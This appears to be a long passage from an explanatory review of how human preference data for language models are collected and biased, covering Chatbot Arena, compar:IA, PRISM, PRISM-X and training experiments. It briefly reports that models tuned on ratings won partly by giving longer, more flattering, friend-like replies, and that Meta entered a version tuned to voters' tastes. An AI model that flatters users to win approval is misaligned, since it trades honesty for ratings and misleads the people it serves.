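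Companies can train their models on Arena's data. A company that connects its model to the site receives every prompt sent to that model, while a developer whose model runs on another company's servers can request only a fifth of the data involving that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data by early 2025.

To measure how useful such data are, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, continuing its training on selected examples. They trained three versions for the same number of steps, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena and the rest from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. Each version then answered 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta.

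| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell slightly. The model had become much better at answering the kind of question Arena's visitors ask, without becoming more knowledgeable in general. Singh and colleagues consider the gain a conservative estimate, because they did not tune the training and large companies have more Arena data.

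The experiment is better evidence about the questions than about the votes, because the model learned from example conversations, not from a reward model trained on people's choices, and an AI system judged the results. An experiment with the same questions and different voters would be needed to show how much the voters' tastes affect a model. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site and had complained to Arena that its model appeared less often than others. That interest is a reason to look closely at their criticism of Arena's rules, but it doesn't obviously explain a doubled win rate.

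A company can also respond to voters' tastes without training on their data, by entering several versions of a model and releasing the one voters like best. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To test the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them, so a company that published only the better score would gain from luck alone. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. When versions differ, some of the gain comes from matching what these voters like.

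In a statement that Willison reproduces, Arena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower. The "human preference" was that of people who visit Arena, and Meta evidently didn't think the customised version was the right one to give everyone else.

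### A government site with visitors from schools

The French government has run a similar site, compar:IA, since October 2024, mainly to collect preferences in French. Users don't need an account and receive no pay, rankings or badges. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with 89% of prompts in French, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026).

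The team built the site for the general public, with plain language and explanations for beginners. They acknowledge that it still attracts people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that promoting it through schools and public institutions reinforces this. Natural science, technology and education account for 32% of prompts, which they think may be due to heavy use in schools. Schools' influence could grow, because PIX, a French platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course. The team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it there in 2026. Students who vote because a teacher set the exercise are hardly volunteers, but the data don't distinguish them from people who found the site on their own.

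How the team presents the site may also affect what visitors ask. The team suspects that publicity about French language and culture encourages visitors to ask about those subjects more than French speakers normally would. Visitors know that the government may publish their prompts, which discourages them from asking about confidential work. The optional prompt suggestions seem to matter less, since people use them for fewer than 6% of queries.

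Because compar:IA collects no information about age, occupation or education, the team can't test any of these explanations or correct for them. They chose not to ask for personal details in order to protect privacy and avoid putting people off. Asking might drive away the most cautious voters, which would change the makeup of the group.

Termignon and colleagues also warn that people on a comparison site tend to write short prompts that test the models, instead of bringing real tasks. One way to avoid this is to ask people who are already using a chatbot for their own tasks. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that these users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but have no incentive to judge carefully and may click at random.

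As a remedy, Cai and Li propose showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model and measuring how often each person picks the stronger one. Someone who chooses at random will pick it 50% of the time. If careful users pick it 70% of the time, someone who pays attention half the time will pick it 60% of the time. The developer can then discard the votes of people who seem careless. The simplest version assumes that the stronger model would win equally often with every careful user. A careful user with unusual tastes, or one who asks about a subject on which the models are equally good, would therefore look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when the assumption fails. Without such a correction, the filter could remove people whose preferences are missing from the data.

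### A paid panel that knows its members

In the *HUMAINE* project, the research company Prolific let voters choose their own topics, as Chatbot Arena does, but recruited the voters itself. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States £9 an hour to compare 28 models. They recruited participants into 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then judged which was better overall and on four narrower qualities.

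To separate the effects of these traits, the researchers gave each model an overall skill score, with adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. They weighted the adjustments to match the census. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model by this measure.

Age made the largest difference to the rest of the ranking. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

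Some ranks would have moved by chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, between 1,848 and 2,636 each, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why ranks moved about twice as far between age groups as between ethnic or political groups. If Arena's voters are mostly young, its rankings may favour models like Magistral more than a representative sample would. Nobody outside the company can check, because the public records don't include voters' ages. PRISM, an earlier collection of paid participants' conversations, also produced a different ranking from Arena's.

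Age groups may prefer different models because they ask about different subjects, even if their tastes are the same. Participants picked their own subjects, and health was the most common, at 12.9% of conversations, followed by sport at 8.8% and technology at 8.1%. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology, a model that was good at technology would do better with younger people even if everyone judged answers in the same way. The statistical model has no term for the subject, so its age adjustments combine the effects of taste and choice of question. Weighting by age corrects for having too few older people, but it can't show what they would have preferred on the questions that younger people asked. Randomly assigning questions from the same set to both groups would separate the two explanations.

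Self-selection also remains within each group. A 60-year-old who does online studies for pay may be more comfortable with computers than most people that age, so the true difference between generations could be larger. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to panels like this one and benefits from evidence that volunteers are unrepresentative. They have published the data, so others can repeat the analysis.

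The choice of subject also limits what voters can judge. Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out differences in safety, and recommend scenarios designed to reveal them. Even with representative voters, a developer who relies on people's own questions may therefore learn a lot about which model is pleasant to talk to but little about which one handles a dangerous request properly.

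### When the same voters become stricter

Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters became harsher over time. They analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in each year to compare directly. The share was higher in 2024 for all fourteen, averaging 23.3% compared with 15.5% in 2023. One possible explanation is that different people were voting. For example, sceptics may have replaced early enthusiasts.

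Individual voters became stricter, so the change did not come only from a different mix of voters. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. Between votes by the same identifier on the same pair of models more than a month apart, it rose by 2.30 points a month, though this figure rests on only 11,642 votes.

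Newcomers became stricter too. For each month later that people arrived, they were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues think people had grown used to better AI elsewhere and raised their standards before they first visited Arena. Later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people, which could explain some of the rise among newcomers.

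Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise. It was 1.63 points a month after adjusting for language, coding, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty, and 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single message. But the records did not include the text of the prompts, so the researchers couldn't check how people judged the same question at different times. They also couldn't tell whether voters expected more or had become better at spotting mistakes.

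If several people share a network address, they may appear as one identifier, and a change in which of them votes could look like one person becoming stricter. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because large shared networks should be among the most active identifiers, and the rise was still 1.83 points a month after the most active 1% were removed. People who returned for a month or more accounted for 6% of identifiers and 29% of the votes, and they may have changed more than those who visited once.

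The voters' stricter standards barely affected which model they preferred. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. A reward model trained only on which answer won would therefore have learned much the same ranking throughout the year. A developer who used "both are bad" votes to decide which answers were acceptable would have mixed a lenient standard from 2023 with a stricter one from 2024.

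Recruiting a stable panel would not prevent this, because the same people can change. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparisons and measuring how judgments of them change. They tried this on eighteen models, and without an adjustment, seventeen would have appeared to be getting worse. Subtracting the monthly changes estimated from other models' pairs reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They recommend publishing the unadjusted figures too, since people who now need more from a chatbot have good reason to be less satisfied with an old one.

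## PRISM: paid participants who choose what to discuss

Participants in PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, chose their own topics, as they did in HUMAINE. This again makes it hard to tell differences in taste from differences in questions, but PRISM includes enough detail about people and their questions that researchers can study the problem.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and paid them £9 an hour. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. The researchers then asked each person to hold six conversations, two of each of three types. In "unguided" conversations, participants could talk about anything. In "values guided" conversations, they chose a topic that was important to them, and in "controversy guided" conversations,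 they chose one that people in their community disagree about.

Participants chose the type of conversation and wrote their own opening message. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, replied. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The 1,396 people who reached the conversation stage held 8,011 conversations and scored 68,371 replies.

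### Country quotas

Participants had to speak fluent English and live in the country where they were born. About 100,000 Prolific workers qualified, and 69% of them lived in the United States or Britain. An open invitation would have drawn mostly on those two countries, so the researchers ran 33 separate studies, most for a single country, and set a quota for each. For the United States and Britain, they used samples that Prolific matches to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they capped each country at 100 places and tried to recruit similar numbers from each region. The final sample included 65 of Chile's 416 eligible workers and 7 of Portugal's 3,284.

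Quotas can limit the number of participants from a large group but can't recruit people who aren't on the platform. Every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa, and 94% of the participants born in the Middle East came from Israel. Participants from the Middle East were especially likely to raise the war in Gaza, which had begun weeks earlier, so almost all of the region's contributions on that subject came from one side.

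The sample was also still mostly White, Western and educated. About 65% of participants were White, 59% had a university degree, and three quarters came from Europe, North America, Australia or New Zealand. Because everyone had to speak English, 99% of the text is in English. In the two census-matched samples, Prolific gives places to other groups if too few people from one group, such as those over 65, accept. The researchers later removed some participants to bring these samples closer to the census, leaving 243 people in Britain and 230 in the United States. The British sample still had too few people over 65, and the American one still had too many White participants.

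Within each quota, people chose whether to join a study of AI. Of those who joined, 84% had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product. Nobody recorded whether the people who saw the invitation and ignored it had used one.

### Who raises which subject

To find out whether different people start different discussions, Kirk and colleagues used software to group opening messages by meaning. About 70% fell into 22 topics, such as religion, recipes, job searches and abortion. For each group of people and each topic, they calculated an over-representation factor:

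over-representation = group's share of the messages on the topic / group's share of all participants

A factor of 1 means the group raised the topic in proportion to its size. Women made up 48% of participants and wrote 168 of the 286 messages on gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or 59%, which gives a factor of 1.23. They raised the topic about 1.7 times as often as men. Non-binary people wrote 14 of the 286 messages, for a factor of 3.5, although only 21 people in the dataset described themselves as non-binary.

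Demographic groups overlap, so the researchers also ran a regression for each topic. It estimated how the chance of raising that topic changed with a person's gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion, and with the type of conversation, while holding the other traits constant. Of the 638 coefficients for personal traits, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level. If none of these traits mattered, about six would be significant by chance.

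People aged 55 and over were more likely than those under 25 to discuss elections and travel, and less likely to discuss relationships or looking for work. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants. Americans asked about abortion more than people from almost every other region.

Together, these traits and the type of conversation explained on average only 3% of the variation in who raised a topic. This measure is always low for rare events, so PRISM's low figure doesn't rule out harmful topic-specific selection. In the earlier political example, group membership explains just 2.8% of the variation in who took part, yet selection reversed the ranking of the two answers. PRISM's figure does mean that a developer can't use someone's age, gender and religion to predict what they will ask.

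Other evidence suggests that people from different backgrounds share many questions. The researchers found 273 small groups of opening messages with nearly the same meaning and measured how mixed the writers of each group were in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region. In 84% of these groups, the writers were as mixed as chance would make them, or more so. Fourteen people asked whether God exists, in almost identical words, and half of them were religious. (The largest group of near-identical messages consisted of 60 people saying "Hello".)

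The 84% figure is less reassuring than it appears. The groups averaged fewer than four messages and covered only about an eighth of the dataset. With so few writers in each group, only an extreme lack of variety would stand out. The researchers compared each group with a 99% range for random groups of the same size. If that range works as labelled, about 1% of groups should fall below it by chance, but 16% did. Many of the least mixed groups concerned national politics: gun laws among White Americans, Scottish independence and Brexit among White Britons, and treaties with indigenous peoples among Australians and New Zealanders.

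The researchers' instructions influenced topics more consistently than personal traits did. Subtracting from the published totals shows that 37 of the 44 coefficients for conversation type were significant. People who chose a controversial conversation wrote more about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, while those in unguided conversations wrote more about recipes, travel and popular culture. Organisers who can't change who signs up can still use a sentence of instructions to change what participants discuss.

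### How the rankings moved

For the second study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using conversations from 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each type. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rankings are now useful only for showing how much the choice of participants and topics could change them.

The ranking method scores each model by the share of time that an endless random walk between models spends on it. At each step, the walk picks another model at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of comparisons that model won against the current one. The walk therefore spends more time on models that win often. Unlike some rating systems that update after each comparison, this method gives the same result whatever order the comparisons come in.

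Zephyr 7B, a small open model, ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Refusals may explain part of this. Across all models, replies that declined to engage scored about 9 points lower than others, after adjusting for length and formatting, and a cautious model has more reason to decline when the subject is abortion than when it is an everyday topic. But the measured style features, including refusals, explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

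Rankings also changed with region. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the United States. Meta's Llama 2 7B dropped seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. These regional changes are less certain than the changes between types of conversation, because the dataset includes only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa. The researchers found that random samples of 100 people gave such noisy results that almost any of the top ten models could rank first. Sixty people would compare each pair of models only about eight times, compared with around 56 times for each type of conversation.

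Among the 14 models that also appeared on Chatbot Arena, OpenAI's models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, while Zephyr did better. The two projects differed in their participants, subjects and incentives, so this comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

### Choosing a model for other people

In the third study, the researchers asked who gains and who loses when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew random groups of participants, treated the existing model each group had rated highest on average as its choice, and then checked how other people had rated that model. They repeated this many times for representative groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and for groups of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Ideally, they would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback, as later experiments have done with different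 countries' data.

Smaller groups more often chose a model that other people liked less. In the American sample, groups of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than representative groups of 100. The representative groups were at least as likely to reach any given level of average satisfaction.

However, groups of 100 White Americans chose models that did slightly better for the population as a whole than the models representative groups chose, but worse for people who were not White. White participants formed a majority, so their preferences carried the most weight in the overall average. A developer who checked only that average would have concluded that excluding participants who were not White improved the result.

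No model satisfied everyone. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a person's top choice when it wrote one of the four replies, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random. The remaining 55% was split among many other models, so the figure doesn't mean that most people would have preferred one particular alternative.

This study doesn't let us tell why the groups chose differently. As Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, men and women may have judged similar conversations differently, or they may have had different conversations and chosen the models that handled those best.

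### Separating the person from the subject

Statisticians call this problem confounding. The person and the subject vary together, so the data can't show which one caused a difference. Confounding can make people with the same tastes appear to disagree, and it can also hide a real difference. Suppose younger and older people compare models A and B on politics and cooking. Each group's overall preference is an average of its preferences on the two subjects, weighted by how often it raises each one.

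| | Share of questions on politics | Prefer A on politics | Prefer A on cooking | Prefer A overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes: younger | 80% | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Same tastes: older | 20% | 70% | 40% | 46% |
| Different tastes: younger | 80% | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| Different tastes: older | 20% | 70% | 50% | 54% |

The first two rows show an 18-point gap between groups that agree on everything. In the last two rows, older people like A more on both subjects, but the totals are identical.

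PRISM includes 40 cases in which at least two people happened to write the same message and scored the same reply, so their tastes can be compared with the subject held constant. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. When one person received the same reply from two or more models, the scores differed by only 6 points, so careless use of the slider doesn't explain the gap between people. Eight people said "hello" and were offered help in the same words, and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. Some of this may reflect how generously people score, not what they want from a chatbot. The people in these 40 cases also chose what to write, and many of their messages were greetings.

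*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the problem as one of cause and effect, in which a user's aim influences both the prompt and the preferred answer. The paper measures the link between aim and prompt with ρ, the probability that the type of prompt matches the user's aim. With two types of prompt and two aims, ρ = 0.5 means the prompt gives no information about the aim, and ρ = 1 means the two always match.

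Suppose users who want cautious answers mostly ask about medicine, and users who want direct answers mostly ask about software. At ρ = 0.9, a tenth of the comparisons come from people asking about the other group's subject, and a reward model can learn from those. At ρ = 1 there are no such comparisons, so the developer can't learn what cautious users want from an answer about software, however much data it collects.

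A direct remedy is for the organiser to choose the questions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used this approach in a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts drawn at random from 60 everyday requests and picked the best of four answers. Three of the answers expressed different values, for example traditional, secular and a balance between the two. People's preferences differed widely within every country, even though they couldn't choose the subject.

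The same team, most of whom worked at Meta, then built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in those five countries. Annotators judged answers to some prompts written by the researchers and to others of their own. The researchers' prompts make it possible to compare different people's judgments, and the annotators' own prompts show what they want to ask. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM normally has one person per prompt.

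Ten people are too few to describe opinion on a single prompt. If a population is evenly split, the share among ten random members will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. But the 2,582 prompts together have more than 25,000 judgments, enough to compare groups across many shared questions. Only a third of the comparisons are in English.

Whatever the questions, people can't show how their preferences differ if the answers are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply offered is secular, nobody can express the first preference. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised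 this to 60%.

Researchers also tested whether models could learn preferences based on particular values from PRISM's prompts. An AI judge chose whichever reply was closest to a given set of values, such as traditional ones, and the researchers trained models on those choices. Models trained on PRISM's original replies beat untrained ones only about half the time, as chance would predict, while those trained on deliberately varied replies won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same AI judge also marked the results, the experiment shows what the data allow a model to learn, not how satisfied real people would be. PRISM's effort to recruit varied participants was partly wasted, because the replies gave them too little to disagree about.

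### Who came back two years later

In September 2025, 530 of the 1,500 participants returned for a second study, which paid £12 an hour. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, describe the returners as demographically similar to the original sample, but that sample includes the returners, which makes the two look more alike. The published totals give the share of each demographic group that came back.

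| Group in 2023 | Original participants | Returned | Share that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 297 | 79 | 27% |
| Aged 25–34 | 454 | 141 | 31% |
| Aged 35–54 | 445 | 170 | 38% |
| Aged 55 and over | 303 | 140 | 46% |
| Men | 757 | 260 | 34% |
| Women | 718 | 265 | 37% |
| Never used a language model | 247 | 103 | 42% |
| Used one every day | 110 | 28 | 25% |

The rates by age depend on the assumption that the second study used people's ages from 2023. Men and women returned at similar rates, as did people with and without degrees. The difference by age is too large to be due to chance. Young people may be more likely to stop using Prolific, for instance when students find full-time jobs.

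People who had never used a language model returned for a second study of AI more often than daily users did. Age could be part of the reason if older participants used AI less in 2023, but the totals don't group participants by both age and AI use, so they can't show whether it is.

People aged 55 and over made up 20% of the original sample and 26% of the returners, a change that probably has little effect on average results. If this age group scored a model 10 points higher than everyone else, the change would raise the model's average by about 0.6 points. Returners could still differ from non-returners in their preferences, which matters more for bias than age does. Anyone can check this by comparing the two groups' 2023 ratings, which are public.

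The returning participants' AI use had changed more than their stated preferences. The share using AI daily rose from 5% to 32%. When the researchers showed them their 2023 statements about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that the statements still represented their preferences, although 47% made some edits when invited to. Seeing their own words may have encouraged participants to agree with them, and those who had lost interest in AI were less likely to return.

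The main experiment tested models that the researchers had trained on the 2023 ratings. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and another also learned a separate adjustment for each person. Returners compared both with the original model, a small Llama 3.1 model from Meta, and with a version that received a written description of the user, without knowing which was which. After one reply, they chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the version with the description 17.7%.

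The pooled model came surprisingly close to the personalised one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that it may have partly personalised its replies by using the questions themselves. If people with similar preferences ask similar questions, a model can learn what those people like without knowing who is asking. Returners who raised the same subjects as in 2023 would then have received well-adapted replies from the pooled model too. This confounding between person and subject would help the model as long as preferences and questions stayed linked, but would mislead it when somebody with different preferences asked the same question.

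Some of the trained models' advantage came from qualities that people reward in the moment. Their first replies were longer, and they flattered users more and acted more like friends. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of being chosen. After adjusting for length, the personalised model still had a clear lead over the original, but the pooled model's lead shrank much more.

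The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play each participant, using that person's profile. Given the same instructions, the simulated participants favoured general policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only the real people raised abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict and immigration to Britain. When GPT-4o read the real conversations and ranked the four models, it picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People had the same favourite in their own ratings and rankings 69% of the time.

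## Experiments that train models on different people's judgments

PRISM's welfare study compared existing models, so it could show which model a group would have picked, but not how a model changes when it is trained on a different group's judgments. To find that out, researchers have to train several models in the same way and change only whose judgments they use.

Earlier work mostly looked at finished models. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues studied which groups' opinions language models tend to reflect. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly young graduates, and their views may have influenced the model, but a model can also resemble a group for other reasons, such as the text it learned from before any rater saw its answers.

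### The same items, different raters

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. All the prompts concerned gender and came from a single set, so the groups could not end up with different subjects, as groups did in PRISM.

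Men saw less toxicity in the answers than women did, and Black participants saw more emotional awareness than White participants did. The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. People who already find most answers considerate may give ratings that change a model less, so the lower scores don't mean that conservatives or Black participants care less about emotions.

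These differences are modest, and Ali and colleagues found that their technical choices had stronger effects. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. People in the same group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in all six groups, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

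Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies to draw 145 raters from PRISM's volunteers. As a group, the 145 matched American adults on seven traits, including religion, education and employment. A second version of the data kept all the raters but weighted each one by the chance of being drawn. The researchers trained Llama models on each version and on the unweighted data, and compared the results with 75 principles from a representative American panel. The models trained on the 145 raters' judgments ranked first under all six ways of combining the rankings, and the models trained on the weighted data did better than those trained on the unweighted data.

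Training on a tenth of the raters therefore worked better than training on all of them, at least by this standard. But PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so the lottery determined which prompts were used as well as who was included. It also drew from every country, so a Chilean could fill a place meant for an American of the same age and religion. The experiment shows that reselecting volunteers can bring a model closer to a chosen reference population, but it can't separate the effect of the volunteers' preferences from the effect of the topics they chose.

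### Separate models for separate countries

Researchers can also avoid relying on self-selected raters by starting from a survey that has already sampled a country properly. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. It took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the population by sex, age and education. Language models then turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with two replies, one of which the person would probably prefer. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

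The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas from a different study of national cultures, which covers matters such as respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. An AI judge placed each answer on a seven-point scale. Training reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the country's own scores by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). People in three of the countries also compared the trained models with the original and chose the one more typical of their country's values. They picked the trained model about 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be chance.

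The five models differed from each other far less than the five countries do, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' scores. In the earlier arithmetic, training could turn a moderate lean among raters into a near-certainty, but here most of the difference between groups disappeared. The training method was partly responsible, since models trained to imitate the preferred replies, instead of learning from comparisons, kept 30%.

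PLURAL is good evidence that models can learn national differences, but weaker evidence of what they would learn from real raters. The survey respondents never saw a chatbot's answer. The language models that wrote the dilemmas had to predict what each respondent would think of such an answer, and may have added stereotypes. The national scores used in the test also came from middle managers, who are not a representative sample of any country.

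### Steering a model with honest ratings

All of these experiments changed the mix of people. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu and colleagues kept the people the same and changed only which items each person judged.

The organiser in their experiment must assign each person a set number of items and each item a set number of judges. Where demographic quotas apply, the organiser must also keep the number of judges from each group fixed for each item. Someone who checked only these counts could not tell a neutral assignment from a slanted one.

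The organiser knows how each person judged earlier items but can't see any judgments of the new ones. A program first uses ratings of similar earlier items to estimate how people in general would judge a new item, then adjusts this estimate for each person. If Alice called past health answers unsafe more often than expected, the program raises its forecast for her on new health answers. It makes almost no adjustment when there is little similar history. It then searches the permitted assignments for the one with the highest total forecast, or the lowest if the organiser wants a lenient model. The chosen people judge the items, and a scoring model is trained on the average judgment of each item but receives no information about who judged it.

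A short derivation shows why, as noted earlier, the organiser can exploit only differences between people that vary with the content. Write the forecast for person i on item p as

forecast = aᵢ + bₚ + eᵢₚ

Here aᵢ is the person's general strictness, bₚ is how unsafe people generally find the item, and eᵢₚ is whatever remains, such as Alice's particular strictness about health. If person i judges rᵢ items and item p has kₚ judges, then

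total forecast = Σ rᵢaᵢ + Σ kₚbₚ + Σ eᵢₚ

where the last sum covers only the assigned pairs. The first two sums are the same under every permitted assignment, because the organiser can't change r or k. Only the third can move.

In the earlier example, suppose Alice has a 70% chance of calling the health answer unsafe and a 30% chance of calling the political one unsafe, while Bob's chances are the reverse. The expected number of unsafe labels is 1.4 if Alice rates the health answer and Bob the political one, and 0.6 if they swap.

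### Safety ratings and driving videos

Liu and colleagues tested the method on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of conversations with chatbots. In one release, 104 people had each rated all 350 conversations, so the researchers could simulate asking a person about only a few of them and look up the real answers. They used 100 conversations as history and 104 for training, with three judgments per person and three per conversation, and tested the trained models on the other 146. They did this for two splits of the data. For comparison, they also trained models on neutral assignments, which they made using random numbers and no judgments.

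In the first split, the neutral models flagged an average of 15.64% of the test conversations as unsafe, and the steered models flagged 72.37%. In the second split, the averages were 0% and 5.02%. The researchers also ran two designs on a larger release of DICES, with 144 people, and later repeated all the comparisons with six more neutral assignments.

| Design | Change in flagged share, against the first two neutral assignments | Change, against six more |
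|---|---|---|
| 104 people, first split | +56.7 points | +63.1 points |
| 104 people, second split | +5.0 points | +5.0 points |
| 144 people, 144 training items | +9.6 points | +8.9 points |
| 144 people, 432 training items | −5.5 points | +6.1 points |

The large jump in the first split came from a fairly small change in the training data, where steering raised the share of unsafe labels from about 35% to 44%. The model flags a conversation when it predicts a more than 50% chance of an unsafe judgment, so a small increase in that chance can change many decisions if many conversations are just below the threshold. Conversely, when the researchers steered the second split towards leniency, the average predicted chance fell by about 10 points, but no decision changed because the neutral models had flagged nothing.

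The first split's baseline is also unreliable. The 15.64% averages two neutral assignments, one of which led to models that flagged nothing and the other to models that flagged about 31%. With only three judges per conversation, which judges happen to be assigned can matter a lot even when nobody is steering. In the largest design, the direction of the effect depended on which neutral assignments the researchers used for comparison, and both 95% intervals included zero. The second split's result failed one of the significance tests. Steering clearly worked in the first split and in the smaller of the two 144-person designs, but the size of its effect varied too much for any one figure to summarize it.

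The results were steadier for a set of driving videos that 48 people had rated for how hazardous they looked. Training used each person's ratings of 18 videos, with three ratings per video. Steering upwards raised the trained model's scores by 3.58 points out of 100, and steering downwards lowered them by 3.46. The share of videos the model marked as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points with upward steering and fell by 9.5 with downward steering.

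The researchers then tested whether the effect depended on content. They kept each person's record of being stricter or more lenient than expected, but shuffled which video each entry belonged to. The gap between the upward and downward models shrank from 7.04 points to roughly zero. As the derivation predicts, knowing that someone was strict didn't help the organiser without knowing what that person was strict about.

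One remedy is to give the organiser fewer choices. When a rule that ignored judgments fixed half of the video assignments in advance, the gap fell from 7.04 points to 2.76, with no loss of ratings. Requiring each person to judge a set number of videos from each group of similar ones also narrowed the gap, but by less. The same kind of quota did not reduce steering on the DICES conversations, perhaps because the groups of similar conversations did not match what people disagreed about.

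This experiment shows what an organiser with detailed records can do by deliberate steering, not how far volunteers' own choices move a model. Volunteers aren't searching for the combination that makes a model strictest, and many of their choices may cancel out. But their workloads aren't fixed, so generally strict raters can also shift the result by rating more items, and volunteers' choices could have larger effects than those measured. A much more direct test would let half the raters choose their items, assign items to the other half at random, and train a model on each half's ratings.

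### Values that were there before the raters

Researchers have also audited existing reward models to see whose opinions they match most closely. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that the models differed in how closely they matched each group, but that the order of the groups was much the same across models. For example, the models consistently matched people with incomes below $30,000 more closely than they matched certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

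An audit can also miss biases by averaging them into one score. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading open reward models score racial and religious stereotypes lower but gender and occupational ones higher, so the biases partly cancel in an overall score. The models that penalized stereotypes most strongly even scored an irrelevant answer above a coherent one that contained a stereotype. Few raters would probably want that, so a reward model's scores do not always match anyone's opinions.

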